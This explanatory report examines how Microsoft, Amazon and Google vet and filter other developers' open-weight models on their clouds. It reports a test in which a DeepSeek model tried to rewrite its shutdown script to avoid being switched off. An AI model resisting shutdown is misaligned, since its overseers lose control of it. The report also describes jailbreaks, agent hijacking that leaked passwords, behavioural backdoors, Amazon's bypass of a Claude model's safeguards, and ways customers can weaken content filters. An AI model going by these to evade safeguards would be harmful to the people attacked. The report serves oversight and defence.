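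Most of the document supports a narrower reading. Microsoft introduces the framework as a way to monitor "Microsoft's most capable AI models". It schedules the screening test during pre-training, after pre-training, after later training and before deployment. A host could run only the last of these tests on someone else's finished model. Microsoft also writes, in its appendix notes on loss of control and harmful manipulation, that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The sentence appears under only two of the five dangers Microsoft tracks, but it describes the framework as a whole.

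The sentence in the appendix makes the narrow reading considerably more likely. The fine-tuning rule is weaker evidence for it. Microsoft would have little need for a special rule for the third-party models it fine-tunes if it already screened every powerful one it sold. But the rule also covers first-party models, which Microsoft would screen anyway, so its purpose may just be to require a new test after a large change.

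Microsoft also says its broader AI governance programme applies to all models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft". That could mean only those that Microsoft both developed and deployed, or all those that it either developed or deployed. A few pages later, the company writes that all models "developed by Microsoft" are subject to the programme, which fits the first meaning better but doesn't rule out the second.

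Even if the programme covers hosted models, Microsoft promises much less under it than under the framework. Microsoft says that models and systems receive "relevant evaluation" and that it reduces the overall risk to "an appropriate level". It does not say which evaluations are relevant to a model that another company trained. The promise to pause deployment when Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk is part of the framework. Microsoft could therefore put Kimi through the programme without testing whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, and break no published rule.

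### How much fine-tuning is substantial

Microsoft treats fine-tuning as substantial when it takes more than a third of the computing used for the base model. The European Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act includes the same fraction. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, shows how much computing that is.

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Each parameter needs about six arithmetic operations per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the estimate should use 37 billion. DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

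Now suppose that Microsoft fine-tunes the model to refuse more harmful requests, using 110,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 110 million tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Microsoft's threshold for this model | One third of the pre-training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Safety fine-tuning | 6 × 37 billion × 110 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
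| Threshold if the base computing is unknown | One third of 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 45,000. To reach it, Microsoft would have to train the model on nearly five trillion tokens, a third of the number DeepSeek used. A cloud company has little reason to train on that much data to adapt an open-weight model for its customers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, takes more computing per example because the model has to generate many answers, but only an enormous project would reach the threshold.

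Some developers do not publish enough information for this calculation. When Microsoft does not know how much computing a third-party model took, it assumes 10²⁵ operations and sets the threshold at a third of that. This default is looser than the ordinary threshold for models that took fewer than 10²⁵ operations and stricter for models that took more. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, it is three times the ordinary threshold and slightly more than the computing DeepSeek used for all of pre-training. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations, it would be a tenth of the ordinary threshold.

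The threshold makes some sense as a rule about capability. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original computing is unlikely to give a mediocre model expert knowledge of virology. But a small amount of fine-tuning can change whether a model will use the knowledge it already has. If 110 million tokens can teach a model to refuse requests, the same number of tokens with different examples could teach it to comply. Amazon acknowledges this danger in its framework, where it promises to make its models resistant to customers who try to remove their safety training through fine-tuning.

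Microsoft also partly recognises the danger. It will repeat a model's deeper assessment if the risk changes materially, such as after significant fine-tuning or when customers gain the option to fine-tune the model. This rule doesn't cover third-party models that Microsoft has never assessed. The one-third rule doesn't cover fine-tuning by customers either, because it applies only to Microsoft's own work.

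### Google's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before Google signed the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists three later versions, ending with version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Google still seems to have been using that version, or one much like it, in the autumn. The changes that Rijo (2026) reported in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* match those in version 3.1, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind introduced in April.

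In its section on scope, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) "focuses on possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". A glossary that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 limits the framework to Google's own models by defining frontier AI models as large, general models whose abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models".

Google's definition of a frontier model is better read as covering only models that Google developed, because "other Google models" implies that the model in question is also Google's. Elsewhere in the framework, Google DeepMind adds "(non-Google)" when it compares a model with one from another company, and it describes its first task as identifying risks that could stem from "our models". The definition could also be read as a test of ability alone, in which case a DeepSeek model that performed nearly as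 well as Gemini would count as a frontier model. Google could have ruled out that reading by writing "developed by Google".

Google DeepMind's procedure would work for a hosted model. The company tests a new frontier model before its first "external deployment", which it defines as a release to anyone outside Google, and offering a model to cloud customers fits that definition. The tests show how close the model is to a critical capability level, at which it could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. The new tracked levels are lower and cover significant but not severe harm. If a model reaches a critical level for weapons, hacking or manipulation, Google DeepMind must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the release.

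Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Microsoft's fine-tuning rule. It treats different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. By that definition, a DeepSeek model that Google had fine-tuned would still be DeepSeek's model, however much Google had changed its behaviour. Google DeepMind says it may check models "not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not promise to, and the check is mainly for new versions of models it has already assessed.

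The table sets out which models each company has to test under its current framework, on the reading that fits the text best.

| Case | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new frontier model the company developed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A third-party model hosted unchanged | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A third-party model the company has fine-tuned | No clear rule | Only above one third of the base computing | Probably not |
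| A third-party model a customer has fine-tuned | No | No | No |

### Other companies' models as a benchmark for risk

Under their frameworks, Google and Microsoft do compare their own models with third-party ones. When Google DeepMind decides whether a Gemini model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether a non-Google model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards is already public. If so, releasing Gemini is less likely to add to the danger. Microsoft likewise considers how much a model would help an attacker beyond the tools already available, "including currently available open-weights models".

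The reasoning is partly sound, because a person who can already get dangerous help from one model gains little from a second. But neither company excludes the models it hosts from the comparison. Google could sell another developer's poorly protected model through Model Garden, then cite that model's public availability as a reason to accept more risk from Gemini. There is no evidence that Google has done this, and the weights would be public even if it stopped selling the model. Still, a framework that covered hosted models would at least make Google assess the model it was using as a benchmark.

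If the frameworks did cover hosted open-weight models, the comparison would also make it easier for those models to pass. The cloud company could argue that its service adds almost no risk because the weights are already public. The strength of that argument depends on how many attackers could run the model without a host. Extending the frameworks to hosted models might not keep many of them out of the catalogue, but it would require the companies to run the tests and make the argument.

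Google DeepMind also gives a reason to extend its rules to the models Google hosts for others. It writes that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them, because society is protected only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google runs the hosted models on its own machines, so it could apply some of those safeguards to them without waiting for the rest of the industry.

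### What the companies told the OECD

The companies had a chance to explain how they treat hosted models in their reports to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a common questionnaire on AI risk. The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Companies that deploy AI can take part, as well as those that develop it. Microsoft and Google reported in April 2025 and Amazon in October.

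Amazon was the most explicit about what it had left out. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" but says the report focuses on its own Nova models. It describes tests of Nova Premier by its own staff and by outside specialists, with Nemesys Insights covering weapons and METR covering automated AI research. It gives no similar account of the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models it was also selling on Bedrock.

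One part of Amazon's report is relevant to hosted models. The company says its trust and safety and fraud teams look for abuse across the AWS cloud, using automated and human monitoring and reports from outside, and block or remove offenders. These teams could catch a customer who misused Kimi, but Amazon does not explain how they would detect misuse of a particular language model.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is mostly about "our frontier models" and the applications Google builds with them. Google says it develops, trains, tests and stores these models within its own infrastructure, which cannot be true of a model that Meta or DeepSeek trained. In its answers on testing and security, Google does not describe safeguards for third-party models in its cloud.

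Microsoft's answers are more helpful because they show how the company treats another developer's model when building a product with it. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the launch of Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft had internal and external red teams attack both the finished product and the underlying model, with and without extra safeguards. The product team then added measures such as a filter that stops the system from imitating a person's voice.

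Microsoft reviewed Copilot Voice under its programme for sensitive uses, which covers systems "developed or deployed by Microsoft" and so includes those it deploys but did not develop. Employees submitted 396 cases to the programme in 2024, and 77 per cent of them involved generative AI. But a system qualifies only if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. Misuse of almost any powerful language model could do these things, yet Microsoft describes the cases mainly as particular applications, such as a tool that drafts summaries for radiologists. It does not say whether adding a model to the Foundry catalogue triggers a review.

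Microsoft's promise on documentation is narrower. It promises model cards, short documents on a model's abilities and limits, for models that "we train and deploy", and gives its own Phi-4 as an example. For cloud services it publishes "transparency notes", such as the one for its OpenAI service. It does not describe the safeguards for other developers' open-weight models, although it had started selling DeepSeek R1 eleven weeks earlier.

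The hosted models may still have had safeguards despite these omissions. Microsoft had already reported red-teaming R1 but did not repeat this to the OECD. The questionnaire did not prompt it to, since none of the questions is about models from other developers. One covers how the company tests whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage", and another covers systems "developed by your organization". The think tank Brookings has also found that the format makes the reports hard to compare, and has recommended stronger checks on their contents.

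### How outside researchers graded the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most direct assessment of whether companies have kept those commitments. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to 16 companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all scored above the average of 53 per cent. Because the scores count only public disclosures, a company that tested its models in secret would score no better than one that didn't test them.

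A good score is weak evidence of how a company handles the models it hosts, because the categories follow the eight commitments and include no separate grade for the treatment of other developers' models. Amazon can earn credit for publishing its tests of Nova even if it has tested none of the Chinese models on Bedrock. Some of the lowest scores, such as the average of 17 per cent for protecting unreleased weights, are irrelevant to open-weight models.

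The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more critical of the frameworks, concluding that they have "weak teeth". It finds that Google DeepMind and four other developers have fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, similarly calls the latest version's new governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

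Amazon and Microsoft also use thresholds without numbers. Amazon's test is whether a model gives an attacker "material uplift", and Microsoft's is whether the uplift is "meaningful", which leaves each company much freedom in judging its own models. This vagueness would be a bigger problem if the frameworks covered hosted models, because Microsoft and Amazon could test the same copy of Kimi K3, disagree about whether the uplift was large enough, and both comply with their own rules. Customers refused by one company could buy the model from the other.

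Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments explicitly address AI supply chains, in which one company may train a model and another may sell it.

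## What the clouds check before they list a model

A cloud company can test a model even when its own rules do not require it to, as Microsoft reported doing with DeepSeek R1. The company can scan the model's files for malicious code or tampering, as it would with any software from outside. It can also test what the model will help people do, since a model with clean files may still help a customer break into a hospital's network.

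Microsoft and Google have described their file scans in some detail. Microsoft has published much less about how it tests the models' behaviour. The most detailed test results for the open-weight models on sale come from government testers, who mostly ran the models on their own machines.

### The time between release and listing

Clouds sometimes list a prominent model within days of its release. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft added the model to its catalogue nine days later. Microsoft took one day to add Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, though it may have started testing earlier, since Moonshot had opened the model to users almost two weeks before.

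Government testers have needed longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the model (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published preliminary results for Kimi K3 within a week, but these covered only hacking. Some of that time goes into writing a public report, which a cloud company does not have to do. Even so, a company that lists a model the day after the weights come out has either had early access or run far fewer tests.

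It could also rely on the developer's tests, and DeepSeek has recently promised more of these. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for offering a model through its own online service and for releasing it as open weights. Before releasing the weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. But all the DeepSeek models the three clouds were selling in November 2026 came out before the policy.

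### Scanning the files

A model arrives as a set of files containing its weights, settings and sometimes program code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in these files so that loading the model runs it. The cloud company has a strong interest of its own in preventing this, because on a managed API the malware would run on its machines.

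In a post of March 2025, Microsoft listed four scans that it runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release:

- a search for embedded malware;
- a search for known and previously unknown security flaws;
- a search for backdoors, such as code that runs arbitrary commands or contacts another computer;
- an analysis of the model's layers and numbers for signs of tampering or corruption.

The scanner came from the security company HiddenLayer. In 2024 Hiep Dang, a vice-president there, wrote that the scanner checked open models before they joined Microsoft's curated collection. A model's catalogue page shows whether Microsoft has scanned it. Microsoft did not define "highest-visibility" in the 2025 post, and it was still using a similar phrase in February 2026. DeepSeek and Llama presumably qualify, but many of the 11,000 models in the catalogue may not. Microsoft sells a separate scanner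 for models that customers bring themselves. According to Microsoft's *AI model security*, it looks for malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets such as passwords.

Microsoft's third scan looks for backdoors in the software sense, meaning hidden ways into the computer. A language model can also have a backdoor in its behaviour. Someone who controls part of the training can teach the model to act normally until a particular phrase appears and then do something harmful. The model's files then contain slightly different numbers but no malicious code, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. Microsoft calls this model poisoning and treats it as a harder problem than malware. Its February 2026 post described research into detecting poisoned models, but the service it mentioned for models in Foundry was malware scanning.

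Google's checks depend on where a model comes from. Google tests the containers (software packages in which models run) that it supplies and scans them for security flaws. For models from "featured partners", it also scans the checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights, to verify that it is authentic, according to Google Cloud's *Explore models*. For models from Hugging Face, the public site where most developers post open weights, Google relies on scans by Hugging Face and an outside scanner. These scans check for malware, secrets and file types that can run code when someone loads them.

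Google blocks customers from deploying a model from Model Garden if those scans find it unsafe. It puts a warning on models that are only suspicious or that could run code from elsewhere, but customers can still deploy them, according to Tutorials Dojo's *Vertex AI Model Garden*, a guide from a training company.

A scan for authenticity only confirms that a model's weights are the ones the developer released. It protects against a forged copy of a DeepSeek model, but not against an authentic one that helps with cyberattacks. Microsoft's four scans have the same limit. In its 2025 post, Microsoft asked how to stop a bad model from compromising the customer's systems or Microsoft's own infrastructure. That question did not cover people outside the cloud whom a customer might use the model to attack, although the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks are mostly about harm to them.

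Microsoft acknowledged that no scan can detect all malicious action, and wrote that a customer's trust in a model should rest above all on their trust in its provider. That is ordinary advice for a business choosing software, but it is less useful as a safeguard against misuse, because a customer planning an attack has no reason to mind that a model is too helpful.

### What Microsoft said about DeepSeek R1

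When Microsoft listed R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in January 2025, it wrote that the model had gone through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of its behaviour and extensive security reviews. Microsoft had not yet made its safety framework public.

Microsoft wrote in the March post that, for especially prominent models like R1, teams of experts "tear apart the software", reading its source code and having red teams attack the system. The catalogue page did not yet have a label for this deeper check, because Microsoft wanted to finish the work before designing one. The post is about security and mostly describes inspecting R1 as software that might harm its user. The "automated assessments of model behavior" in the January statement are better evidence that Microsoft also tested what R1 would help with.

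Microsoft gave no results in either post. It did not name the harms it tested for, compare R1 with another model, or say what result would have kept R1 out of the catalogue. An outsider therefore can't tell whether R1 did well, or did badly and went on sale with a filter. The second is quite possible, given what CAISI later found. A filter can be a reasonable response to a bad result, but customers who deployed R1 on rented machines instead would need to know about the result, since they would be responsible for adding their own filter.

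Microsoft has said less about safety testing for later Chinese models than it did for R1. Its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not mention safety testing, and Microsoft disclaims any safety evaluation of the models that Fireworks AI runs for Foundry customers. Microsoft singled out R1 because it was front-page news in January 2025. If Microsoft checks models more thoroughly when they get more publicity, an equally capable model that attracts less attention may get only the file scan.

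In their reports to the OECD, Amazon and Google write about behavioural tests mainly for models they developed. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* does the same.

### A safer version of R1

Microsoft also retrained R1, which a host can do only because the weights are open. R1 refuses many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Microsoft wanted the retrained model, MAI-DS-R1, to answer those questions and to produce less harmful material.

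For the first purpose, Microsoft's staff wrote or gathered about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias. For the second, Microsoft used 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data, according to *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's page on Hugging Face. These examples showed a model how to respond safely and when not to comply. Microsoft explains in its Azure catalogue entry, also titled *MAI-DS-R1*, that it ran both sets of questions through R1 to generate the reasoning and final answers, which would help the new model keep R1's way of working through a problem. Microsoft gathered the last of the data and began training in March 2025, two months after R1 came out.

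Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 answered most of the questions R1 had blocked, kept R1's reasoning ability, and outperformed R1-1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. According to a description on the model marketplace OpenRouter, MAI-DS-R1 also did better on harm benchmarks. All these claims appear in product descriptions, and the first concerns censorship, which has little to do with whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

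Even if the 460,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, to allow for R1's long written reasoning, the amount of training would be only about a thousandth of the threshold for substantial fine-tuning in Microsoft's current framework.

MAI-DS-R1 is the clearest case of a cloud company improving the safety of another developer's open-weight model. Microsoft kept the original R1 in its catalogue alongside it, so customers got the safer version only if they chose it. On OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, no provider served MAI-DS-R1 after 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*.

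### What government testers found

CAISI published the first detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

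The DeepSeek models' safeguards did very badly in CAISI's tests. A jailbreak is wording that gets round a model's training to refuse. When CAISI used a common one, R1-0528, which it called the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested R1-0528 as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and found it on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to obey hidden malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' passwords.

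Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said these results showed that "American AI dominates", and the White House had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models as part of its AI strategy. That is a reason to look closely at the evaluation's design, though CAISI's later findings have not all favoured American companies. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published no tests of that model's safeguards. It described its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which all three clouds sell, as covering capability, censorship and adoption.

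GLM-5.2 had much better safeguards than DeepSeek's models, though with one large gap. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks it had tried. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. When it worked as an agent, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also resisted attacks that an automated system designed for it longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

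But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. None of the ten tasks stated a criminal purpose, and security professionals do similar work legally. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks if the user avoids openly malicious wording. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results do not show how useful the model would be to someone making a biological weapon.

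Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", citing a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. That is a fair description of DeepSeek in 2025 but fits GLM-5.2 less well, which is a reason to test each model before listing it instead of judging Chinese models as a group.

CAISI and AISI tested both whether Kimi K3 would attempt attacks and how well it could carry them out. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the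 testers had deliberately made it possible to break into.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the cyberattacks in the tests. On a set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on 20 on average. The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Amazon, which now runs Kimi K3 on Bedrock, could so read an official warning about the model's safeguards before it could download the model.

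Such results go out of date quickly. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on the browser test and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57. In September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee does not name the developer in that passage, and the developer may have had a commercial interest in the finding, but NIST also identified the new model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The model was presumably GLM-5.3, which Amazon sells. A cloud company that tested GLM-5.2 carefully in July and assumed the next version was much the same would have been badly wrong within about two months.

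### Bare weights and cloud services

Almost none of these results describe what a customer gets from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. It did not test the cloud services that host the model and warned that they might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". It also ran the DeepSeek weights locally in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

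The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI says it tested the safeguards of Claude and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, including separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 without any added filter, because that is how the model would run if someone hosted it themselves. The comparison is therefore accurate for a customer who rents a machine and loads the weights, but it probably exaggerates the gap for one who uses a managed API with a good filter.

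A test by Concordia AI gives a rough idea of how much filters can matter. ChinaTechNews reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. The test measured whether the model resists being switched off, not whether it helps criminals, so guardrails may not reduce CAISI's figures by the same proportion.

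| Model | Testers | What they ran | Result for safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST, September 2025 | Bare weights | Responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | The model on CAISI's own setup | None published |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Bare weights | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no browser-attack tasks |
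| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | A hosted model, before the weights were public | Did not stop attempted attacks |
| A DeepSeek model | Concordia AI, November 2026 | With and without a provider's guardrails | Tried to prevent shutdown in 12% and 40% of cases |

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are in the best position to fill this gap. Each could run CAISI's kind of test on its own service, with its filter on and off, and publish both results. The results with the filter off would matter to anyone who deploys the model themselves. Customers could then also compare Kimi K3 on Bedrock with Kimi K3 on another cloud.

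### Amazon's work on Claude Fable 5

Amazon has shown that it can test another company's model thoroughly. In June 2026 its researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong protections, and had given a less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

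Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called US officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

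The severity of the flaw is still disputed. Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached abilities that threatened national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports his view, reporting that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough that Amazon and the government, which both worked with Anthropic on the review, could check it.

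Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer at AWS, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections further. She also wrote that AWS considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole", as well as to its customers, when it releases models.

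The sentence has no exception for open-weight models, so it naturally applies to Kimi K3. Amazon treated a user's ability to trick Fable 5 into routine work on software flaws as urgent, and Kimi K3 attempted full attacks in government tests without being tricked. Amazon can't ask Moonshot to fix every copy of Kimi K3, as it could ask Anthropic to fix Fable 5, but it could put a classifier like Anthropic's in front of its own copy on Bedrock.

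Fable 5 deserves more attention than Kimi K3. The model underneath it is far better at hacking, so a complete failure of its safeguards would do more damage. The safeguards also achieve more, because an attacker who can't get past them has no other way to use the model, whereas an attacker whom Amazon refuses access to Kimi K3 can download it. But that doesn't justify giving Kimi K3 no attention, especially when customers lack the machines to run a trillion-parameter model themselves.

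Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also helping Anthropic draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The score for what it adds is low if weaker, widely available models can already do the same thing. As open-weight models improve, including those the clouds sell, the same jailbreak of Claude will therefore count as less severe.

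### Refusals and withdrawals

Google blocks files that Hugging Face's scans find unsafe, but this guards against malicious code in the files, not the model's abilities. A refusal over abilities would be harder to recognise from outside, because a cloud company can simply leave a model out of its catalogue. For example, Google's October 2026 list has no managed version of Kimi K3. This may be because of safety concerns, or because Google lacked spare processors or an agreement with Moonshot.

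Fable 5 disappeared from all three clouds in June 2026 after a government order, and returned once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 everywhere at once, which no company could do with Kimi K3.

The US government has also restricted its own use of DeepSeek. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order does not stop cloud companies from selling the models to anyone else. Google added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to its catalogue five days before the ban and an updated version four weeks after it.

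## Filters on prompts and answers

After a cloud company lists a model, the main safeguard against answering harmful requests is a content filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Microsoft turns one on by default for the open-weight language models it sells through a managed API. Amazon and Google mostly leave filtering to the customer, and none of the three appears to filter by default when customers deploy a model themselves.

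Suppose a customer, without using a jailbreak, asks a hosted DeepSeek model to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. Whether a filter stops the request depends on the cloud, how the model is delivered and the customer's settings.

### Microsoft's managed API

On Microsoft's managed API, the request goes first to Azure AI Content Safety, a group of classifiers that run separately from the language model. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The classifiers rate the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and by default they block anything rated medium or above. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, and the classifiers rate that too before the customer gets it. Microsoft also checks prompts for jailbreaks,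 and answers for copyrighted text and code.

The ransomware request would probably pass. It contains no hate, sexual content or self-harm, and Microsoft defines violence mainly as language about physical attacks and weapons. The jailbreak classifier has nothing to detect because the customer did not use a jailbreak. Whether the customer gets working ransomware then depends on the model's training. DeepSeek's models did badly at refusing such requests in CAISI's 2025 tests.

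Microsoft applies the default filter to nearly all the models it sells directly, which include Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Microsoft, the filter also applies to the models that Fireworks AI runs for Foundry customers, unless the customer picks a different configuration. Microsoft filters these models without having evaluated their safety.

Microsoft does not filter audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, or embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. These exceptions hardly matter, but the one for two Llama 3.2 models that accept images matters more. Microsoft filters only their text inputs and outputs, so a harmful request inside an image would bypass the filter on prompts.

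Another exception is older serverless endpoints, which customers create in the "classic" version of Foundry. There the filter works only if the customer's software calls the model through Microsoft's Model Inference API. Microsoft warns that customers who use a different API get no filter unless they add Content Safety separately.

### Who can weaken Microsoft's filter

All customers can change the severity thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, so a criminal who opens a new account with a credit card would probably not qualify.

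But that criminal could raise the threshold from medium to high without asking anyone. The classifiers would then let through text rated medium, a level that Microsoft defines as including "depictions of seeking and executing harmful instructions". A well-meaning customer could make the same change by mistake, because Microsoft labels the high setting "most restrictive" in its documentation even though it blocks only the most severe content.

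The approval rule also seems not to apply to the older serverless endpoints. In the classic documentation, Microsoft tells customers they can turn filtering off with a toggle when they deploy a model or afterward.

Customers who build agents in Microsoft's agent service have another way to change the filter. An agent inherits the filter of the model it uses, but if the customer gives the agent a different filter, that one replaces the model's, even if it is weaker. The agent's filter checks tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other programs, only if the customer adds that check, which is still in preview. An agent that breaks into a network does so mainly through tool calls, so a filter that checks only the user's request and the final answer could miss most of the attack.

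### Managed compute

If the customer runs the DeepSeek model on managed compute, no built-in filter checks the ransomware request. Microsoft tells customers who want filtering there to call Content Safety from their own software, which someone seeking ransomware has no reason to do.

In June 2026, Microsoft launched a new version of the service that made this gap much harder to defend on the grounds that the customer controls the machine. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) explains that the customer chooses a model, a template and a type of chip, and Microsoft does nearly everything else. It supplies the software that runs the model, installs security updates and distributes requests among the chips. Requests to these models go to the same web address as requests to filtered models, and a programmer can switch between the two kinds of model by changing the model's name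 in the code.

Microsoft could therefore put a filter in front of these models too. It lists the missing filter as a limitation of the public preview, which suggests that it may add one later. But Microsoft says that managed compute in the earlier classic portal had no content filtering either.

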